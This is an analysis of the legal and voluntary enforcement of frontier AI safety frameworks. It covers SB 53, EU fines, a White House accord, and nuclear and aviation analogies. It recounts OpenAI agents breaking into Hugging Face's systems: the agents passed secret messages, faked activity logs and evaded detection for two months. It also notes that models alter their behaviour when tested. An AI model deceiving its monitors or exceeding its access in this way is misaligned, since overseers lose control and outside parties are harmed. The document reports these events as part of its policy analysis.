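| Gain from the breach | Chance of detection and proof | Other losses needed |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 50% | None |
| $10 million | 50% | More than $19 million |
| $10 million | 10% | More than $99 million |
| $200 million | 50% | More than $399 million |
| $200 million | 10% | More than $1,999 million |

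The fine could be enough to make a company publish a document on time, since being late saves it very little, but it does almost nothing to make a company delay a valuable product. In the fourth row, the fine is only 0.25% of the deterrent. Restoring the original $10 million maximum would not help much, because the other losses would still have to exceed $390 million.

OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A $1 million fine is less than a millionth of that valuation. The total could be larger if a court counted each model or each day as a separate violation, but SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations.

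The EU's maximum fine is much larger. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined €600 million. With a 50 percent chance of detection, that would deter a breach worth up to €300 million, even if the company faced no other losses. AI Frontiers doubts that this is enough, because many AI companies already spend far more than they earn and might treat a fine as another expense. The chance of a fine also depends on how willing the Commission is to impose one. Under the Act's timetable, it could not fine these developers until August 2026.

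By early December 2026 no fine under SB 53 or the EU rules had become public, but OpenAI had already faced some of the other losses in the model. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, a group of state attorneys general wrote in *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that they intended "to take decisive action". The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena on 24 August, although Alabama has no equivalent of SB 53. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had been building an AI accountability programme since at least February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He opened a formal investigation of the breach in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*,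 2026).

An investigation can hurt a company much more than a $1 million fine, through legal fees, the release of embarrassing documents and worried investors. SB 53 may therefore matter more because it gives grounds for an investigation than because of the fine that could follow. It could also make violations more likely to be detected, because it protects safety staff who report them to the Attorney General.

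### Does the law reward vague promises?

A company that knows the Attorney General will enforce its framework has a reason to write vague limits, because it is harder to prove that a company broke a vague limit than a precise one. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex, the company could defend itself by calling the wording ambiguous. SB 53 requires a company to cover ten subjects, but the Assembly committee pointed out that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what the company discloses. A company would probably be safest legally if its framework described a process at length and promised very little.

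Anthropic has separated its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. It still uses its older and better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it says it will use separate documents where regulators' requirements exceed or differ from what the policy covers.

This arrangement could let a company put its ambitious promises in a document that is hard to enforce, and only promises that are easy to keep in the document that the state will check. But the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, for which the scaling policy has no separate threshold, so the legal document is broader in that respect.

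SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from weakening its voluntary scaling policy. The company dropped its general duty to pause less than two months after the law took effect. Even if the policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, the law would have required only that the company publish the change and its reasons, which it did.

The best reply is that SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to abandon a promise silently. Before 2026, a company could leave a framework on its website and stop following it. Now it must either follow the text or publicly change it. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban applies to statements in any document, so it could cover a voluntary policy too. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues warn developers in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation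 May Serve as a Model* that California's false advertising law could also cover such a policy. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would make companies publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks.

A court may eventually have to decide whether a company can settle the meaning of an unclear rule in a model's safety report, as OpenAI tried to in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. If it can, the company may not need to amend its framework and justify the change. Fortune reported that, after the Hugging Face breach, experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the disputed safeguards.

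SB 53 probably encourages companies to be honest about changes and cautious about what they promise. A regulator could counter that caution by demanding more detail, which New York's office will have some power to do. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. It presents the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. If that is the law's purpose, a vague framework fails to serve it even if the company follows the framework perfectly.

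### Why the Hugging Face breach didn't count

SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a hearing on 10 August that OpenAI's breach "did not meet the threshold". The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
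- harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The breach caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the law's provision on deception could have applied. That provision excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated this exclusion by reporting that it covers the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

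The agents seem to have deceived OpenAI. Mission Local's summary of METR's findings says that they left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. The state's conclusion is therefore easiest to defend by arguing that the deception did not show a materially greater catastrophic risk. That is a judgement, and an official could reasonably have decided the opposite about a group of agents that broke into another company.

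A report to the state would not have told the public much anyway. SB 53 exempts these reports from public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, combined information from them each year, starting in 2027. OpenAI voluntarily revealed far more, but it limited what outsiders could investigate. METR and Redwood Research agreed to examine only 18 days of activity and not to assess how well OpenAI had responded.

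The EU code is better suited to this kind of incident because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt. But one of the models was unreleased, so OpenAI might have argued that the code did not cover it. Wiener believes that his vetoed bill would have covered the breach, though he is not neutral about the bill and was running for Congress at the time.

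### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. These duties would address what went wrong at Hugging Face much more directly than a duty to report deaths does.

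*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura said the rules could create a "moat" by imposing costs that OpenAI can afford and smaller competitors can't, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules in 2025, warning that early-stage companies often could not absorb such costs.

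The suspicion is weakened by the fact that SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and would affect a start-up only if California extended them. OpenAI had already decided to pay for this monitoring, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A more likely commercial motive is that a law would make Google, Anthropic and Meta pay too, which a company can sincerely want. OpenAI also had a reputation to repair, and neither of its proposals would have raised the fine for breaking the law.

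### The White House accord

The federal government chose another voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that developers of frontier models should set up:

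1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

This structure is sensible, and its last two layers are easier to check than most of the promises companies made to the White House in 2023, because anyone can ask whether a company has appointed an auditor and a board committee. But the accord is only a page long without the signatures, and it sets no deadline for adopting the structure and no penalty for failing to do so. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The text says laws might eventually make sense. Amodei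 called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. In *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, Deutscher (2026) reports that Trump also said he was considering a ten-person safety committee and would name an "AI czar" within days. Deutscher adds that several of the recommended practices were already in place. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced new arrangements with outside evaluators within seven weeks of signing, but Altman had promised OpenAI's before the accord, so the accord probably did little to bring that one about.

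Congress could go further. By 4 December its members had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. None has become law. The Trump administration has mostly wanted federal law to replace state rules that it considers burdensome, and in December 2025 it ordered the creation of a task force to challenge them in court. A weak federal law that overrode SB 53 could leave companies with fewer duties than they have now.

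### Faster than the content codes

Frontier safety frameworks gained legal force much sooner than comparable codes for online content.

| Rules | First voluntary version | Legal force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU hate speech code | May 2016 | January 2025 | 8 years 8 months |
| EU disinformation code | 2018 | July 2025 | About 7 years |
| Australian misinformation code | February 2021 | None, after the government abandoned a bill in 2024 | No legal force |
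| Frontier safety frameworks in California | September 2023 | January 2026 | 2 years 3 months |

Part of the reason is that California required little that was new. Anthropic said SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills generally failed and those that resembled industry practice passed. A government can act quickly by turning voluntary frameworks into law, but the law then inherits their weaknesses.

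The two European content codes and the California law also gained legal force in different ways. Platforms dropped parts of the disinformation code before it gained legal force. The California law requires large AI developers to address all ten subjects but lets them choose how much to promise on each. That is an improvement if the main problem is companies that publish nothing. It does much less to stop companies from weakening their promises to hold back a dangerous model, as the leading companies were doing when these laws arrived.

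Legal rules can also become stricter after they pass. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported in December that California lawmakers wanted to station independent safety auditors inside the leading companies. That would go further than the audits they removed from SB 53 a year earlier.

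## Where the comparison with content codes may mislead

AI developers differ from shops, advertisers and social media platforms in ways that could make a forecast based on those industries wrong. AI companies may keep their promises less well because their worst failures are hard to count, regulators know much less about the product, and a company that keeps a promise can lose its lead. But they may also keep them better, because there are only a few leading companies, an accident at one could hurt them all, and some of their founders and staff want the rules to be binding. American nuclear plants also had a shared reputation to protect after 1979, and their self-regulation seems to have worked much better than most content codes.

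### Failures that are hard to count

A few hundred test purchases are enough to estimate how often shops sell adult-rated games to teenagers. Years without an AI catastrophe are much poorer evidence that safety frameworks work, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how poor. Suppose that weak frameworks leave a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year and good ones cut it to 1 percent. The chance of ten quiet years would be

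0.98^10 = 82 percent with weak frameworks

0.99^10 = 90 percent with good ones

Someone who began the decade thinking the frameworks were equally likely to be weak or good would end it only 53 percent confident that they were good.

AI failures can also build up before anyone notices, whereas content platforms at least knew which posts users had reported. Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, write that OpenAI repeatedly failed over two months to detect what its agents were doing, even though this all happened on the company's own systems.

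A lower chance of detection should make AI companies worse than platforms at substantive compliance. It shouldn't affect procedural compliance much, because a missing safety report is as easy to spot as a missing disinformation report.

### Regulators know less, and delay costs more

Like AI companies, platforms knew more than their regulators, but AI companies control more of the evidence. Amodei admitted that Anthropic has this control when he said of its long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, notes that a report's length does not show how complete it is.

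More disclosure might not be enough for overseers to assess frontier models accurately. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for overseeing AI, from software used in criminal sentencing to the voluntary commitments of frontier labs. The sentencing software was a trade secret, but anyone with statistical training could have assessed it if given access. Recent frontier models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so an overseer could misjudge them even with full disclosure.

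Rost acknowledges that the labs' commitments were also the weakest of the six institutions, so the comparison can't show whether capable models or weak rules cause the problem. Either explanation suggests that oversight of AI companies will be worse than oversight of platforms for now. But if weak rules are the main cause, better rules could fix much of the problem.

Because delay is costly, AI companies may also comply less well than the record of content codes suggests, at least with promises that hold back a product. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI start-ups running at huge losses worry more about falling behind, which could soon put them out of business, than about a rare disaster. Anthropic has since had two profitable quarters and sold shares to the public, so it is less likely to run out of money, but it now has public shareholders to satisfy.

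Stafford and colleagues modeled technology races and found particular dangers when competitors are closely matched. They also found that spending on safety can increase risk if it encourages a developer to release a less mature system sooner. Their paper is one of 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology.

### A few companies with a shared reputation

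Only six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. Members of such a small group can watch one another more easily than thousands of advertisers can.

A small group of developers also makes fewer independent mistakes. Trout describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which many developers each decide alone whether something is safe and the most mistaken one determines the outcome, even if they all mean well. If each developer had a 5 percent chance of wrongly releasing a catastrophic model, the chance that at least one did so would be 26 percent with six developers (1 − 0.95^6) and 79 percent with thirty. But the group may not stay small. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

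A bad accident at one developer could hurt all of them. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it. This shared risk gives careful companies a reason to police careless ones, but careless companies can also benefit from the others' good name. The chemical industry had the same motive after Bhopal, yet its Responsible Care program did little to reduce members' pollution.

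Companies that share a reputation may also protect each other. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging facts about both companies began to come out. According to Trout, other plant owners pressed the two to settle. So the small number of AI companies is a reason for optimism mainly if they set up a body that can inspect them.

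### How American nuclear plants policed each other

The nuclear industry did set up such a body after Three Mile Island, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It still inspects and grades plants and gives their operators recommendations, relying mostly on peer pressure. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits a private but highly critical review process and the involvement of top executives from every American nuclear station.

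Insurance also strengthens INPO. Plant owners set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums. An owner that ignores a bad inspection may pay more, and one that leaves INPO can't buy this cover. Owners therefore have a much stronger reason to stay in INPO than X had to stay in Europe's disinformation code.

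The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can revoke a plant's licence, backs both. Trout cites a case in which INPO got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by leaking damaging information to the regulator. The standard history of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success.

A year after the accident, American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time. By 2010 they had run more than 90 percent of the time for three years. The improvement is impressive, but running time measures reliability more directly than safety, and other things changed besides INPO.

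Lochbaum (2008) pointed out that INPO's standards are meant to be higher than the regulator's, so a plant that falls short of the regulator's must already have fallen short of INPO's. That happened at Davis-Besse, where INPO, the operator and the regulator all failed before a near miss.

Accounts differ on how much the regulator mattered to INPO. Claims Journal says that INPO doesn't depend on federal authority or costly penalties, while Trout considers the regulator's power and the constant threat of more regulation important. Trout's account is more convincing because INPO turned to the regulator when it needed to remove an executive. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered an INPO-style body for drilling companies, but only in addition to strong federal regulation, as Claims Journal also reported.

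### Aviation, and what AI companies lack

Aviation deals with rare disasters by collecting reports of smaller problems. Companies must report certain safety incidents, and they share the information with each other and the authorities. Staff can also report problems to a confidential database, according to the World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022). Near misses are much more common than crashes, so the industry can count them and learn from them.

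AI companies could do the same, and California's narrow definition of a reportable incident is a missed opportunity. But *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) warns that AI changes quickly, and that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly.

In their Oxford study, *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Simpson, Ortega and Trager examined nuclear power and aviation to see what AI companies could learn. They drew four lessons from each industry, using regulatory documents, incident statistics and case histories. They concluded that voluntary initiatives can have an important role in AI safety because these initiatives use the companies' own expertise and resources. They made five recommendations to industry bodies and two to national regulators, so they don't treat voluntary action as enough by itself.

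The study chose two industries in which such bodies had been key to improving safety, so it is good evidence that voluntary initiatives can work, but it can't show how often they do. Responsible Care would be an obvious third case.

AI companies also lack most of what supported INPO.

| American nuclear power | Frontier AI in the United States |
|---|---|
| An industry body inspects every plant | The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, works on best practices, research and information sharing |
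| The industry's mutual insurer requires membership | By late 2025, new AI insurance covered only small and medium accidents |
| A federal regulator can revoke a licence | No federal regulator licenses AI developers |
| Most owners had local monopolies when INPO began | Labs compete for the same customers, staff and investors |
| A famous accident had already happened | The Hugging Face breach hurt nobody |

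The Frontier Model Forum could take on inspections, and Congress could create a regulator. Trout proposes requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer they own together. He works for an AI insurance company, so he has a stake in the idea, but he concedes that insurance alone isn't enough. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, had liability insurance before the accident.

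Competition would be harder to change. A nuclear plant that must shut down for a year loses a lot of money, so safety and profit often go together there, but an AI developer often makes more money by releasing its model sooner. Plant owners could also share safety methods without helping a rival take their customers, whereas METR found that Anthropic withheld much of its evidence on research speed for competitive reasons.

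Hatz notes that comparing two very different technologies can still be useful, because it helps to know that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. INPO's record may show that peer pressure works best when the peers are not competing with each other.

### The "race to the top"

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. In what he calls a "race to the top", one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and its rivals copy it to avoid losing staff, customers or good publicity. In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that once a few do, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

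The most important difference between AI companies and the companies behind content codes is probably their employees. Many AI researchers worry about AI, whereas few people join a cereal company out of concern about its products. Skilled AI researchers are also scarce enough that employers care what they think. Compliance should therefore be somewhat better than the record of content codes suggests. But the main evidence for Amodei's theory is his own account, and rivals can take an interest in a practice without adopting it.

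The history of safety frameworks gives the theory some support. OpenAI published a framework soon after Anthropic did, and Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes a burst of new frameworks around the Paris summit. But governments had set a deadline by then, so Anthropic's example can't fully explain the burst.

Embedded evaluators are a more recent case. Anthropic promised them permanent access on 12 September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI announced more limited arrangements two months later. The timing fits the theory, but OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation after a serious breach and faced questions from several attorneys general.

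Companies can copy weaker promises too. By mid-2026 all four leading American developers had weakened or abandoned their promises to pause. The more demanding steps that Amodei announced in November would be a better test, because no incident prompted the training delay and no law required it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals for legislation have so far been received coolly outside Anthropic. It would be good evidence for the race to the top if rivals adopted a similar delay or waiting period, and evidence against it if they copied only the easy practices or if Anthropic dropped the demanding ones because nobody followed. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

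Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The strategy therefore gives Anthropic a moral reason to stay ahead, which also serves its own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that he was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf expects the company's outside evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron, unless the government enforces their role. Founders' sincerity is a reason to expect more voluntary caution than platforms showed, but only weak evidence that this caution would survive a close race.

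### How much can a few codes predict?

Four of the nine content codes scored earlier had full outside measurement. Two of these, the codes for American games and music, could generously count as clear successes. If the four were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 7 to 93 percent. But the sample isn't random, because researchers tend to study famous codes.

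Such a small count can't support a numerical forecast on its own. The case for outside measurement depends more on the larger studies of pollution and on the simple model of a company's incentives. That model should also apply to AI companies, though nobody knows how strongly. It is therefore safer to predict which arrangements will work better than to predict how well they will work.

Rost states in advance which findings would count against his claims, and anyone making forecasts about AI companies should do the same. The most useful predictions are those that differ depending on which of the rival comparisons is used.

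| Test | If AI companies behave like most content code signatories | If the rival view is right |
|---|---|---|
| By 30 June 2027, how many of OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI publicly adopt a wait of at least 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones? | None | At least one (race to the top) |
| By 29 September 2027, how many of the accord's six signatories have named an outside auditor for their AI safety controls? | Three or fewer | Four or more (race to the top) |
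| By 31 December 2027, has an industry body announced that it has inspected at least three leading American labs against a common standard? | No | Yes (nuclear power) |

Anyone could check these from public announcements. A law that required one of these steps would void that test, because the companies would no longer be acting voluntarily. This could happen to the second test. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.
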